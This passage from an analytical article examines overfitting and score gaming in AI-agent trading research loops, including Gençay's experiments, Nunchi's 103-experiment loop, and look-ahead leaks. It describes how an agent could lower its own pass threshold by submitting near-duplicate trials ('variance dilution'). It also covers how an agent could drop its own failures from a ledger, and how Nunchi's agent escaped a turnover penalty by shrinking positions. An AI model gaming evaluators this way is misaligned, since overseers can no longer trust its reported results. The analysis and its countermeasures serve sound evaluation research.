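For example, if the winner among 102 trials ranks 30th from the bottom in the test half, ω is 0.29 and λ is −0.89, so the split counts as overfitted. When selection is useless, the winner is equally likely to take any rank in the test half, so the PBO is about 0.5.

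For the monthly rule found in a random walk, the PBO was 55%. Bailey and colleagues then repeated the search on prices with a real monthly pattern, created by raising the returns on the first five days of each month. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, not much higher than before, but the PBO was only 13%. The PBO distinguished the two backtests, although the 5% cut-off that they describe as customary would have rejected both.

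The PBO measures only relative performance. If all the strategies are good and nearly equal, the winner's rank is arbitrary and the PBO is high. If all of them lose money but one consistently loses least, the PBO is close to zero.

The estimated probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) also depends on which trials go into the table. Leaving out failures makes the PBO too low, and so does adding strategies that were never likely to work, because the winner easily outranks them. When earlier results guide later proposals, Bailey and colleagues want only the final result of each search in the table. A research loop is this kind of search, so a researcher following their advice would have to run the whole loop many times and compare the winners, which takes far more computation than reusing the steps of a single run.

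### An agent judged by its own trial count

*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, August 2026) applied both corrections to strategies found by language models. The agent built each strategy by calling a fixed set of tools and could not write code. The tools let it pick measures such as past returns or trading volume, combine them into a forecast, and choose one of several ways to turn the forecast into a portfolio. The system checked every call and returned an error for each invalid one so that the model could correct it. With these checks, 99 of 100 proposals from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were valid. When the model had to write out whole strategies without such checks, all 60 proposals failed.

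The restricted tools also excluded any measure that used future data, and they sent every candidate through the same evaluator, which recorded it in a trial ledger. *N* and *V* therefore came from the ledger rather than a researcher's memory.

The main search covered 453 large US stocks, with a design window from 2017 to 2021 and a holdout from 2022 to 2025. The simulation included the costs of commissions, bid–ask spreads, market impact and borrowing shares. GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies, prompted by a rotating list of 20 hints such as momentum or low volatility. The ledger reached 102 trials.

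The best strategy traded against recent price moves, using trading volume and the relative strength index, a common gauge of recent gains against recent losses. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the design window, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks. The threshold for 102 trials was 1.21. If the returns are treated as normally distributed, the DSR is Φ[(1.69 − 1.21) × √5] = 0.86, which matches the reported figure and is below 0.95. On the holdout, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It gained 4.7% in four years, while holding the stocks gained 40.8%.

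This apparent success of the deflated Sharpe ratio is partly due to the test's strictness. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for multiple testing, multiplies the *p*-value by the number of trials. It would give a ratio of 1.69 over five years a *p*-value of about 0.008, and the strategy would have passed. Luck alone therefore does not easily explain the score, and the strategy may have used a real pattern that lasted until 2021. The holdout also does not prove the strategy worthless, because its 95% confidence interval, from −0.80 to 1.14, excludes a true ratio of 1.69 but not one of 0.6.

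Gençay repeated the experiment in several forms:

| Search | Trials | Best Sharpe ratio, design window | DSR | PBO | Sharpe ratio, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, US stocks | 102 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, US stocks | about 80 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4.1, five shorter repeats | 18 each | not given | 0.15–0.29 | not given | 0.59–0.70 |
| Agent search, 39 funds | 20 | 0.37 | not given | 0.80 | −0.23 |

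Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 tried 39 different combinations of measures, compared with GPT-4.1's 22, but found none as good as GPT-4.1's best, even in the design window.

All five repeats settled on the same kind of strategy, which trades on sudden increases in volatility, and made between 26% and 33% on the holdout. Gençay concludes that the discovery is reproducible but the evidence for it is insufficient. Reproducibility adds little evidence here, because three of the five runs chose nearly identical strategies and all five used the same prices. Their holdout ratios were also close to the 0.60 from holding the stocks, so the profits may have come mostly from a rising market.

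The last search in the table used 39 exchange-traded funds covering stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies, with a design window from 2007 to 2016 and a holdout from 2017 to 2025. The PBO, calculated before anyone looked at the holdout, was 0.80, a sign that the winner would do poorly, and the winner lost 21%. Gençay counts this as a successful prediction. In the main search, however, the PBO was 0.01 and the winner disappointed just as clearly. Most of the other candidates there were losing money, so the winner kept its rank while its profit disappeared. Gençay's table also included every candidate in the ledger, which Bailey and colleagues advise against for guided searches, and the weaker ones may have pushed the PBO down. With one correct prediction and one misleading one, these experiments provide little evidence of how well the PBO forecasts failure.

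The procedure rejected all of these strategies, so Gençay ran passive benchmarks through it to check that it didn't reject everything. On the holdout, a strategy passed if the 95% confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio excluded zero. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 passed with a ratio of 0.85 (interval 0.24 to 1.53), as did an equal investment in all 39 funds, with a ratio of 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46). These were easy cases, because nobody had picked the benchmarks from a search and prices mostly rose during the nine-year holdout. Even a portfolio with random weights gained 23% over that period. A trend-following strategy with strong support in earlier research gained 55% but did not pass.

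The benchmarks also show that a DSR depends on how someone found a strategy as well as on its returns. Holding the US stocks had a DSR of 0.99 when Gençay treated it as a single strategy chosen in advance. The same returns had a DSR of 0.45 when measured against the threshold from the agent's 102 trials.

Older human ideas did no better than the agent's. Standard strategies based on momentum, low volatility and short-term reversals never had a DSR above 0.62, even when Gençay halved the trading costs or changed the number of stocks. Gençay also tested rules from personal trading in gold, which were fixed in advance, so almost no correction for selection applied. They gained 34% in the design window, then lost 13% on the holdout while gold itself gained 257%.

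### Why an agent's trials are hard to count

Both corrections depend on the list of trials, and an agent's trials are often variations on one idea. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), a follow-up published in November, audited 53 more searches, most with about 100 trials. Based on the correlations between their returns, 100 trials were equivalent to only 6 to 8 independent ones on one measure and 10 to 32 on another. In a typical GPT-4.1 search, more than 60% of candidates had returns that correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of an earlier candidate.

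Duplicate trials can raise or lower the deflated threshold. Take ten independent trials with variance *V*, for which the threshold is 1.57√*V*. If the agent adds nine copies of each, *K* rises to 100 while the variance hardly changes, so the threshold increases to 2.41√*V*, even though the copies give no new chance of a lucky result. If the agent instead adds 90 copies of a trial with an average score, the variance falls to *V*/11 and the threshold drops to 0.76√*V*.

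Duplicates distort the PBO too. If the trials include ninety copies of a poor strategy, the median is at that strategy's level, so nearly any winner ranks above it and the PBO approaches zero. Ninety near-copies of the winner instead move the PBO towards 0.5, because the median is then at the winner's own level.

One response is to group similar trials and count each group once. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to nine groups. The strategy still had a DSR of only 0.40, because its monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.09 was below the threshold of 0.11. Counting all 2,304 trials separately, with the same variance, would have more than doubled the threshold.

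Grouping is reasonable after a search has finished but risky while it is running. An agent that must beat a threshold based on its own trials can lower that threshold by submitting mediocre near-copies. Gençay calls this variance dilution and shows that adding one average trial to a ledger of *N* lowers the threshold by a fraction of about (1 − 1/ln *N*) / (2*N*), or 0.4% per copy at 100 trials. Counting only the independent trials would make this more effective, since the copies would then reduce both *V* and *N*. Gençay therefore uses the full count during the search and reports the smaller one afterwards.

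Gençay inserted 30 near-average trials into the records of 12 real searches, which lowered the threshold by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum variance limited the fall to 0.05, and never letting the threshold go down prevented it. It is less clear whether a model would discover this trick by itself. GPT-4.1's median share of near-duplicates was 69% when it could see the threshold and 65% when it could not. With three runs of each kind, that difference could easily be chance.

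The follow-up also tested a rule that a search must clear the threshold before it may report a discovery. Under this rule, 36 of 37 searches reported finding nothing, while all 16 searches without it named a winner. The confidence interval on the holdout included zero for every selected strategy, with or without the rule, so the rule made the reports more cautious without producing better strategies. Gençay did not plant a real signal in the data, so the test can't show how often the rule would reject a good strategy. The follow-up also found that a search could stop once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. This happened after eight or nine trials and cut the number of trials by about 90%, but without a planted signal, the test can't show how often stopping so early would miss a signal that a longer search would have found.

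A ledger can also undercount trials, because it records only what reaches the evaluator in one project. Gençay's five repeats each faced a threshold based on 18 trials, although together they had tested 90. A researcher may have tried other ideas on the same prices years earlier. A language model trained on the finance literature also proposes ideas that survived other people's backtests, and no ledger contains the ones that failed. Undercounting does limited damage because *K* grows slowly with the number of trials. If a search of 100 independent trials really drew on 1,000, the threshold should be only 29% higher.

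*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) cautiously counts all 545 trials in its ledger, including many tests of forecasts that never produced a Sharpe ratio. Those trials can't be used to estimate the variance of Sharpe ratios, so the calculation uses the theoretical sampling variance instead. This also prevents variance dilution, because adding mediocre copies of a strategy doesn't change the theoretical variance. But with only 139 days of test data, the threshold for one strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualised. Hardly any genuine strategy could pass, so failing the test is only weak evidence that a strategy lacks merit.

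The deflated Sharpe ratio can't be calculated reliably if the trial history is incomplete. In that case, *QuantCortex* (2026), a system for auditing backtests, instead reports ordinary performance figures and confidence intervals, and states that they apply only to the strategies in the study.

### A strategy that reads tomorrow's return

The planted look-ahead strategy comes from Gençay's August experiments. It had access to each stock's return a day in advance. The agent could not have built it with its tools, so Gençay added it by hand. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design window and 51.5 on the holdout, and its DSR was 1.00.

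No correction for selection can catch such a strategy, because its score doesn't come from selection. The deflated Sharpe ratio compares the winner's ratio with the best that luck would produce across many trials, but luck would need more than 10¹³⁰⁰ independent trials to produce a ratio of 34.7 over five years. The PBO also fails, because the strategy uses future data in all 16 blocks and so ranks first in every training half and every test half. The holdout contains the same leak, which is why performance there looked even better.

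Gençay describes the planted strategy as an extreme case. A subtler leak that raised a worthless strategy's Sharpe ratio to 1.5 would look like an ordinary success. Simulator errors can go unnoticed in the same way. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that a strategy can pass every test for selection bias and yet have a materially different Sharpe ratio when another program runs the same backtest.

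A faulty trial can also distort the correction for the other trials. Gençay kept the planted strategy out of the ledger because its huge score would have inflated the variance. Adding it to the 102 trials of the main search would have raised the threshold from 1.21 to nearly 9, and no valid strategy could have passed. It is therefore sensible to remove known faulty trials from a ledger, but an agent allowed to decide which trials are faulty could also remove its ordinary failures.

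## Strategies that exploit the formula of the score

A strategy can score well without leaked data or a lucky search, because every performance statistic leaves out something that matters to an investor. The Sharpe ratio, for example, depends only on the average and standard deviation of returns, so it doesn't reflect their order, how the strategy earned them, or any loss that hasn't happened yet.

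Economists worked out most of these tricks while studying hedge funds, whose managers earn fees on reported returns and often keep their positions secret. *The risk of informationless investing* (Weisman, 2003) linked such "informationless" strategies to bias in measuring hedge fund performance. A research loop that keeps whatever scores best favours the same strategies, even without fees and even if the agent isn't trying to game the score.

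| Score | A way to raise it without a signal | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | Trade a few times and keep the rule if every trade wins | How few bets the record contains |
| Sharpe ratio | Hold assets whose quoted prices are out of date | Part of the true volatility |
| Sharpe ratio | Sell insurance against rare crashes | The crash, if the sample has none |
| Sharpe ratio | Take more risk after a bad start, less after a good one | The larger possible loss |
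| Win rate | Close winning trades early and hold on to losing ones | The size of the losses |
| Maximum drawdown | Keep most of the money in cash | The missing profit |
| Total return | Own the market while it rises, if possible with borrowed money | That anyone could have done the same |
| Information coefficient | Forecast assets that the portfolio never holds | Whether anyone can trade on the forecast |

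### Few trades and old prices

Suppose a strategy makes *n* one-day trades in a year, each with the same gain *g*, and otherwise holds cash that earns nothing. If *f* = *n*/252 is the share of days with a trade, the average daily return is *fg* and the standard deviation is *g*√(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing the first by the second and annualising gives a Sharpe ratio of about √*n*, whatever the gain. Four winning trades are enough for a Sharpe ratio of 2. A rule whose trades are coin flips has a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four, while a worthless strategy that trades every day has only about a 1 in 44 chance of reaching a Sharpe ratio of 2 within a year.

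Some evaluators require a minimum number of trades. In *The Evolving Trader*, jestersimpps describes a system in which a language model evolves trading strategies, and warns that optimising the win rate produces "strategies that never trade". The system gives a score of zero to strategies with fewer than ten trades, and adds a bonus that grows with the number of trades up to 50. Going from 10 trades to 50 adds only 0.08 to the score, the same as raising the Sharpe ratio by 0.32. An agent could also raise the count by splitting one order into several, if the evaluator counts each part as a trade.

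Old prices make a strategy look less risky than it is. Suppose a fund owns assets that seldom trade, so the return it reports each month is the average of the true returns for that month and the month before. If the true returns are independent, the mean reported return stays the same but the variance halves, which raises the Sharpe ratio by 41%. A backtest has a similar bias if it carries forward the last prices of many thinly traded assets, because a market-wide fall then reaches the portfolio's value over several days instead of one. Calculating the ratio from annual returns removes nearly all of this bias, because a delay of a month hardly changes the total for a year.

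### Selling insurance against a crash

Consider a strategy that earns 0.5% in a normal month but has a 1.25% chance each month of losing 40%. Its expected monthly return is

0.9875 × 0.5% − 0.0125 × 40% = −0.006%,

which is practically zero. An investor who reinvests everything does slightly worse, with a long-run growth rate of about −1.7% a year. Yet the chance that a three-year backtest contains no crash is 0.9875³⁶, or about 64%.

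If normal months also vary with a standard deviation of 1%, a typical backtest without a crash has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.7. With one crash in the three years, the ratio is about −0.3. A search will keep the strategy if the sample has no crash and reject it otherwise, so any strategy it keeps was tested on data that omits the main risk. If an agent tests ten such strategies in markets that crash independently, at least one will almost certainly have no crash in its three-year backtest.

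Corrections for selection offer little protection. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) penalises negative skewness and extreme returns, but it measures both on the sample, and a sample without a crash has neither. With a normal month's variation and no correction for other trials, the strategy's DSR would be above 0.99. A one-year holdout has an 86% chance of containing no crash, so it would probably not expose the strategy either.

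Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculates how much data it takes to measure the probability of a rare event. If the event has annual probability *p*, the standard error of its observed frequency over *T* years is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*T*). For an event with a 5% chance each year, reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes 475 years of data. Having a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once takes about 59 years.

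Lo also invented a fund, Capital Decimation Partners, to show how good such a strategy can look. It sold put options on the S&P 500 that lasted one to three months and paid the buyer if the index fell by more than about 7% (Foster and Young, 2007, *The Hedge Fund Game*). According to the economics blog Econbrowser, the strategy would have turned $100 million into $2.7 billion between 1992 and 1999, with a gain every year, while holding the index would have produced $367 million. The fund never existed, so its record was a backtest, and it covered a period that happened to be good for selling put options.

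*Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) cites press reports about Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998. The fund appears to have sold put options on US stock indices as part of its strategy. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

Selling insurance can earn a real profit, because buyers may pay more than the expected loss. *Option Strategies* examined data from 1985 to 2002, which include the crash of October 1987, and found annual Sharpe ratios of up to 1.69 for selling options. The results remained statistically significant after allowing for the unusual shape of the returns. Cal Lutheran's *Goodhart's Law and Investment Returns* (2014) reports investment researcher Antti Ilmanen's similar view that selling options, holding illiquid assets and carry trades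 (which typically borrow at low interest rates to invest at higher ones) all earn something like an insurance premium.

A short backtest is little help in telling a good premium from a bad one. If the monthly chance of a crash in the example were 0.75% instead of 1.25%, the strategy would earn 2.4% a year on average. The probability of three years without a crash would then be 76% instead of 64%, so seeing such a record is only weak evidence for the better case.

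### Giving up the best returns

The Sharpe ratio can rise when a strategy gives up profit, because an unusually large gain increases the standard deviation, which the ratio uses as its measure of risk. Returns of 10%, 10%, 10% and 50% have an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 20%, so the ratio is 1. Cutting the last return to 20% lowers the average to 12.5% but the standard deviation to 5%, and the ratio rises to 2.5.

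Goetzmann and colleagues show how much variable gains can lower a Sharpe ratio, using an imaginary analyst who always knows which firms in each industry will do better over the coming year. The analyst buys the better half and sells the worse half short. Between 1981 and 1999, this strategy would have earned an average of 64% a year with no losing years. Its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26 because the gains varied in size.

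They then derive the highest Sharpe ratio that someone without any skill can reach by trading options. For each possible outcome, let *p* be its true probability and *p̂* the probability implied by option prices. Because investors pay extra for protection against bad outcomes, *p̂* exceeds *p* when the market falls a long way. The best portfolio has a return above the risk-free rate of

*x̄* + (*x̄*/*S*²) × (1 − *p̂*/*p*),

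where *x̄* is its average excess return and *S* is the maximum Sharpe ratio. The square of that maximum equals the average of (*p̂*/*p*)² minus 1. The portfolio therefore loses most in the outcomes that other investors fear most.

In the main example, a stock has an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.631, with a risk-free rate of 5%. Selling call options, which pay the buyer if the stock rises above a set price, exchanges large gains for cash and raises the ratio to 0.731. Adding put options raises it to 0.743, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.748. The options are all fairly priced, so the improvement requires no forecasting skill. In a year when the stock fell 30%, however, this combination of puts and calls would lose about 75% of the portfolio's value.

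These figures use annual returns. With monthly returns, the maximum improvement for the same stock shrinks from 18.6% to 1.4%, and with daily returns it would be even smaller. A typical backtest uses daily returns, so this effect is a minor concern, at least in a model where prices never jump. The danger to a research loop comes mainly from crashes that are missing from the sample. Switching to annual returns would expose old prices but leave the most room for gaming with options.

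A later paper by the same four economists, *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), found that gaming can substantially affect popular performance measures even when trading costs are high. It also derived a measure that resists such gaming. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* had already shown that switching to a related measure doesn't help much. The information ratio, which replaces the risk-free rate with a benchmark such as a stock index, has the same maximum as the Sharpe ratio.

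### Changing risk along the way

Doubling every position for a whole backtest leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged, but doubling positions halfway through doesn't. Goetzmann and colleagues calculate how much risk to take after a given start. If the average excess return so far, *h*, is positive, with a Sharpe ratio of *S*ₕ, and the future Sharpe ratio is *S*, the best target for the future average is

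*h* × (1 + 1/*S*ₕ²) / (1 + 1/*S*²).

If the average return so far is negative, taking as much risk as possible maximises the expected Sharpe ratio for the whole test. Suppose that a strategy averaged −2% a year, with a volatility of 15%, over the first 40% of a test, and has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 from then on. Keeping the same volatility would give an expected ratio of about 0.29 for the whole test. Extreme borrowing would raise it to about 0.43, because the later returns would dwarf the early losses. The adjustment is smaller after a good start. If the early average were 14%, the best target for the rest of the test would be 8% a year, slightly below the 9% that the strategy would earn at its old volatility.

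A trading rule can raise its Sharpe ratio by adjusting how much it buys in response to its own past results. Many backtests give strategies these results for deciding how much to buy. The method uses no future data, so a check for look-ahead would find nothing wrong. According to Goetzmann and colleagues, the evidence on whether human fund managers behave this way is mixed. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) shows that managers who maximise the ratio over a short period harm investors with a longer horizon, even if market returns are independent from one period to the next.

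### Why returns alone cannot expose the trick

Foster and Young prove that a manager with no skill can copy any record of returns above a benchmark, with a probability that is easy to calculate. Suppose the manager has $100 and wants to report an excess return of 10%. Ignoring interest, the procedure is as follows:

1. Sell 110 options that each pay $1 if the market falls below some level. Choose the level so that each option costs 1/11 of a dollar, or about 9 cents.
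2. Add the $10 from the sale to the fund, which now has $110, exactly enough to pay every buyer.
3. If the market stays above the level, keep the $110 and report a 10% gain. If it doesn't, hand everything to the buyers.

Put options usually cost at least as much as their expected payout, so the chance of ruin is at most 1/11. More generally, a manager who tries to multiply the fund by *x* has at least a 1/*x* chance of succeeding. The chance that the 10% trick works ten years in a row is therefore at least 1.1⁻¹⁰, or 38.6%. With fees of 2% of assets and 20% of the excess return, an unskilled manager who starts with $100 million can expect to earn more than $40 million over those ten years.

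Until the crash, the copied returns are identical to a skilled manager's, so any score based only on returns must be identical too, however many statistics it combines. The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using return histories alone. Investors also need to see the managers' positions and strategies.

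An evaluator in a research loop can check a strategy more thoroughly than a hedge fund investor can, because it can inspect the code and every trade, and run the strategy through a simulated crash. Banning options would not be enough, since Lo showed that a manager can create the same payoffs by trading the underlying asset. Buying more of a stock as it falls and selling as it rises resembles selling a put option on it. A search could find such a rule even if the strategy's code never mentions options.

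Foster and Young point out that a manager's intentions make little difference to investors. Someone who knowingly hides the risk and someone who mistakes luck for skill produce the same returns. An agent can also hide risk without intending to, so an evaluator can't rely on signs of deception in its written reasoning.

### Market drift and forecasts nobody can use

A rising market inflates the Sharpe ratio of any strategy that tends to own it. Suppose the market earns 15% a year above the risk-free rate with 12% volatility, which gives a Sharpe ratio of 1.25. A rule that owns the market on a random 70% of days earns 70% of the excess return with 84% (√0.7) of the volatility. Its Sharpe ratio is about 1.05, although its choice of days contains no information. This is how a rule and its opposite could both pass the discovery stage of Zhang's tests on exchange-traded funds.

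The usual remedy is to estimate a strategy's beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the market, and subtract beta times the market's return from the strategy's return to get its alpha. The random rule has a beta of 0.7 and an expected alpha of zero. Another test is to compare the strategy with versions that trade on random days but own the market just as often.

Alpha has its own weakness. The option portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio, built on the stock in Goetzmann and colleagues' example, has an alpha relative to that stock of

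*x̄* × (1 − 0.631²/0.748²),

or about 3.2% a year if the portfolio has the same average return as the stock. Borrowing to enlarge the portfolio makes the alpha as big as desired. All of it comes from fairly priced options, so a positive alpha can't prove skill when returns have an unusual shape.

The information coefficient (IC) is calculated without a portfolio, so accurate forecasts for stocks a fund can't trade can still raise it. Suppose a model forecasts returns of +4%, +3%, +2% and +1% for four large stocks, and −1%, −2%, −3% and −4% for four tiny ones. The tiny stocks return exactly what the model forecast, while the large ones return +1%, −1%, −1% and +1%. The IC is 0.84 across all eight stocks but zero among the large ones, so a fund that can trade only large stocks gains nothing from the model.

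An agent rewarded for IC could raise its score by concentrating on small, illiquid stocks whose prices are easier to predict but expensive to trade. This is a plausible risk rather than a documented case of gaming. In Chen and Welch's figures, published predictors earned less among larger stocks than across all stocks, which suggests that the gap in predictability exists in real data. Calculating the IC only on assets the portfolio may hold, weighted by likely position size, would remove much of the incentive.

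### Nunchi's 103 experiments

In March 2026, a project called Nunchi's *auto-researchtrading* applied Karpathy's loop to trading. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, could edit only the strategy file. The strategy traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price without an expiry date, on Bitcoin, Ether and Solana. Each experiment ran on the same nine months of hourly prices, from July 2024 to March 2025. The loop kept a change if it improved this score:

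score = Sharpe ratio × √min(trades/50, 1) − drawdown penalty − turnover penalty.

The drawdown penalty is 0.05 for each percentage point of maximum drawdown above 15%. The turnover penalty is 0.001 for each multiple of capital traded per year above 500. A strategy scores −999 if it makes fewer than ten trades, has a drawdown above 50% or loses more than half its capital.

The formula prevents some of the tricks described above. A strategy can't win with four lucky trades, and a large loss within the nine months would count heavily against it. But the formula gives no protection against a crash outside those months.

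Over 103 experiments, the Sharpe ratio rose from 2.7 to 20.6. Nunchi's headline figure is 21.4, and Nunchi does not explain the difference. Every experiment in the table had thousands of trades and a drawdown below 8%, so any gap between the Sharpe ratio and the score must come from the turnover penalty.

| Experiment | Sharpe ratio | Score | Implied turnover penalty | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
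| Baseline | 2.724 | 2.724 | 0 | 9,081 |
| 15 | 8.823 | 8.393 | 0.430 | 2,562 |
| 37 | 11.125 | 10.305 | 0.820 | 3,212 |
| 56 | 14.666 | 14.592 | 0.074 | 4,205 |
| 72 | 20.099 | 19.697 | 0.402 | 6,283 |
| 86 | 20.498 | 19.859 | 0.639 | 7,534 |
| 102 | 20.634 | 20.634 | 0 | 7,605 |

Between experiments 86 and 102, the score rose by 0.775, of which 0.136 came from the Sharpe ratio and 0.639 from the disappearance of the turnover penalty. Nunchi credits the smaller position size, 8% of capital per asset, with removing the penalty, but lists the gain as "+0.6 Sharpe". The number of trades barely changed, while the penalty implies that annual turnover fell from about 1,139 times capital to at most 500 times.

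This worked because halving every position halves turnover but leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged, provided costs are proportional to trade size. The average return and the standard deviation both halve, so their ratio stays the same. An agent can therefore escape the penalty by shrinking the strategy, without trading any less for each dollar of profit. The agent followed the rules, but the change defeated the penalty's purpose if the penalty was meant to discourage strategies that trade too much for what they earn. If it was meant to limit market impact, smaller orders are a legitimate improvement.

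The penalty explains little of the overall rise, since nearly all of the 17.9 points came from the Sharpe ratio itself. Choosing the luckiest of 103 worthless strategies can't account for a ratio this large, although Septryana (2026), in *Karpathy's Autoresearch Pattern*, writes that the result "screams overfitting". With nine months of data, the best of 103 independent worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.9. The agent built on earlier successes instead of drawing strategies at random, which can push the ratio higher, but the expected best of even a million independent worthless strategies is only about 5.6.

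Market drift is also an unlikely explanation. The final strategy has a reported gain of 130%, with at most 8% of its capital in each of three assets, and it can bet on falls as well as rises. Prices would have had to rise enormously for simply holding such small positions to produce that gain.

A Sharpe ratio of 20 is possible in principle. The strategy made about 28 trades a day, and many small, independent gains produce steady daily profits. The imaginary analyst's ratio of 4.26 does not limit this strategy, because that analyst chose stocks only once a year. But the rules in Nunchi's final strategy are simple and widely known, which makes such a large advantage hard to believe. Five of its six signals measure whether the price has recently been rising or falling. The sixth, a test for low volatility, votes for buying and selling at the same time, so it does not indicate direction. When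 it is active, three of the other five votes are enough to open a trade.

Removing a feature can fit noise just as adding one can. Nunchi concludes that "simplicity wins" because several of the largest gains came from removing features. But the agent chose each removal because it improved the score on the same nine months, so simplicity offers less protection than this suggests. Nunchi also attributes 5 points of Sharpe ratio to shortening the relative strength index from the standard 14 hours to 8. It says 14 hours is too slow for cryptocurrencies, but the evidence comes from the same data the agent used to select the value.

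Septryana also calls the trading costs optimistic for large orders. Nunchi assumes a fee of 0.05% for market orders plus 0.01% for slippage, the difference between the expected and actual price. The final strategy incurred no turnover penalty, so it can't have traded more than about 375 times its capital in nine months. Even if that limit is measured against its final capital, its profit after costs was at least 0.15% of the amount traded, so costs would have to more than triple to eliminate it. Underestimated costs alone are unlikely to explain the profit on an account that started with $100,000, though they could matter for a much larger one.

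The most likely remaining explanation is an error or unrealistic assumption in the simulator, perhaps combined with overfitting, though this is an inference. The simulator does not seem to reward every strategy, since three of the five reference strategies that Nunchi tested lost money and one never traded. A fault could still favour the kind of trade that the agent found.

Nunchi reports no results on unseen data. Its documentation calls the nine months a "validation period", but every experiment used them for selection, which makes them the design window. Septryana notes the lack of an out-of-sample or live test. By March 2026, almost a year of later prices was available for an out-of-sample test. SourcePulse's *auto-researchtrading*, a summary of the repository, repeats the Sharpe ratio of 20.6 without mentioning that this test is missing. Its section on limitations covers only restrictions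 on editing files and how to run the loop.

Nunchi's documentation also doesn't state what price the simulator fills orders at. With a turnover of 375 times capital in nine months, an average error of 0.1% in that price in the strategy's favour would add 37.5% of capital to its profits.

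## Leaked future information and unrealistic trading assumptions

A research loop that tries hundreds of ideas on a flawed simulator and keeps the best will probably find and select one that exploits the flaw, while a person who tests only a few may never encounter it. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of using future data by accident, and doing so adds 3 to its Sharpe ratio. After 300 candidates, which take about a day at twelve experiments an hour, there is a 95% chance that at least one contains the leak. On four years of data, the best of 300 worthless strategies without a leak has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.4, so the loop will almost certainly select the leaking one.

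An agent can exploit leaked future information without intending to cheat or knowing that the leak exists. In loops such as MadEvolve, which show the model its earlier successes, later candidates can inherit the leak, and the search then refines strategies that depend on it.

Zhang describes a real campaign that tested 138 hypotheses about hourly Bitcoin contracts on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. Only one passed the formal test, and it predicted a window's outcome using trading volume from that same window, which a trader would have known only after the window closed. Corrections for selection cannot catch such errors, as Gençay's planted strategy showed.

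### Leaks in market data

The simplest leak shifts a position one row earlier. In the eight-day example of crossing moving averages, each closing price determined whether the investor owned the stock on the following day. If the code applies that position to the same day instead, the strategy still gains from the rises on days 4 and 5 but avoids the fall on day 6. Its five-day return increases from 0.97% to 3.9%, and its annual Sharpe ratio from 1.6 to 9.7.

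Correctly dated data can still leak future information if it was changed later. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, cite revised financial statements, corrected news articles and summaries that an agent writes into its own memory after a trade. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, write that web searches are especially hard to confine to the past. Pages change while keeping their original publication date, and search engines rank old pages by the clicks and links they received later. They cite a case in which a search restricted to documents from before 2020 returned material shaped by the events at the US Capitol in 2021.

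Even a plain price history can leak future information. When a company splits each share into 20, data vendors divide all earlier prices by 20 so that the chart shows no drop. A stock that traded at $400 in 2015 then appears as $20. In a backtest, a rule that buys low-priced stocks will therefore pick companies that later split their shares, usually because the price had risen a lot.

Quantpedia's *Guardrails Make the Researcher* measured this effect while an AI agent was replicating nine published anomalies, which are patterns in stock returns that standard theory does not explain. The agent bought low-priced stocks and sold high-priced ones short. The portfolio grew about 500-fold with adjusted prices but shrank towards zero with the prices investors saw at the time. The Sharpe ratios differed by about 3.5 points in the out-of-sample years, so a holdout test would have appeared to confirm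 the false result.

Another leak comes from normalising data, which usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the code calculates these from the whole sample, each normalised value contains information about later ones. Suppose a price starts at 100 and moves up or down by 1 on each of the next two days, depending on a coin flip. A rule buys when the price is below the average of all three days' prices and sells short when it is above. On the first day, the price is below the average if the next move is up and above it if the next move is down. On the second day, it is below the average only if it has just fallen and is about to rise, and above only if it has just risen and is about to fall. Otherwise it equals the average and the rule doesn't trade. Every trade in the backtest is therefore profitable before costs, even though the price moves are random.

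This rule never loses money on coin flips. Calculating each day's average only from data up to that day removes the leak. Dividing returns by their full-sample volatility is a milder version of the same mistake, because it reveals how volatile future returns will be but not their direction.

Survivorship bias arises when a backtest uses today's list of companies. Suppose an index had 100 members ten years ago, and 90 survived and gained 50% on average, while 10 failed and lost everything. Holding all 100 would have earned 35%, but a backtest on the survivors shows 50%. The bias can be far larger for a rule that buys stocks after a steep fall. Suppose 20 of the companies lost half their value, after which 8 failed and 12 gained 60%. The rule would have lost 4%, but on the survivors alone it appears to gain 60%, so a search on such data will favour buying companies in distress.

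A backtest that uses only active tickers can leave out many companies. Quantpedia's agent used a data set of US stocks from 1998 to 2025 with about 30,000 active tickers and 31,000 delisted ones, so a list of only active tickers would have left out about half of the total.

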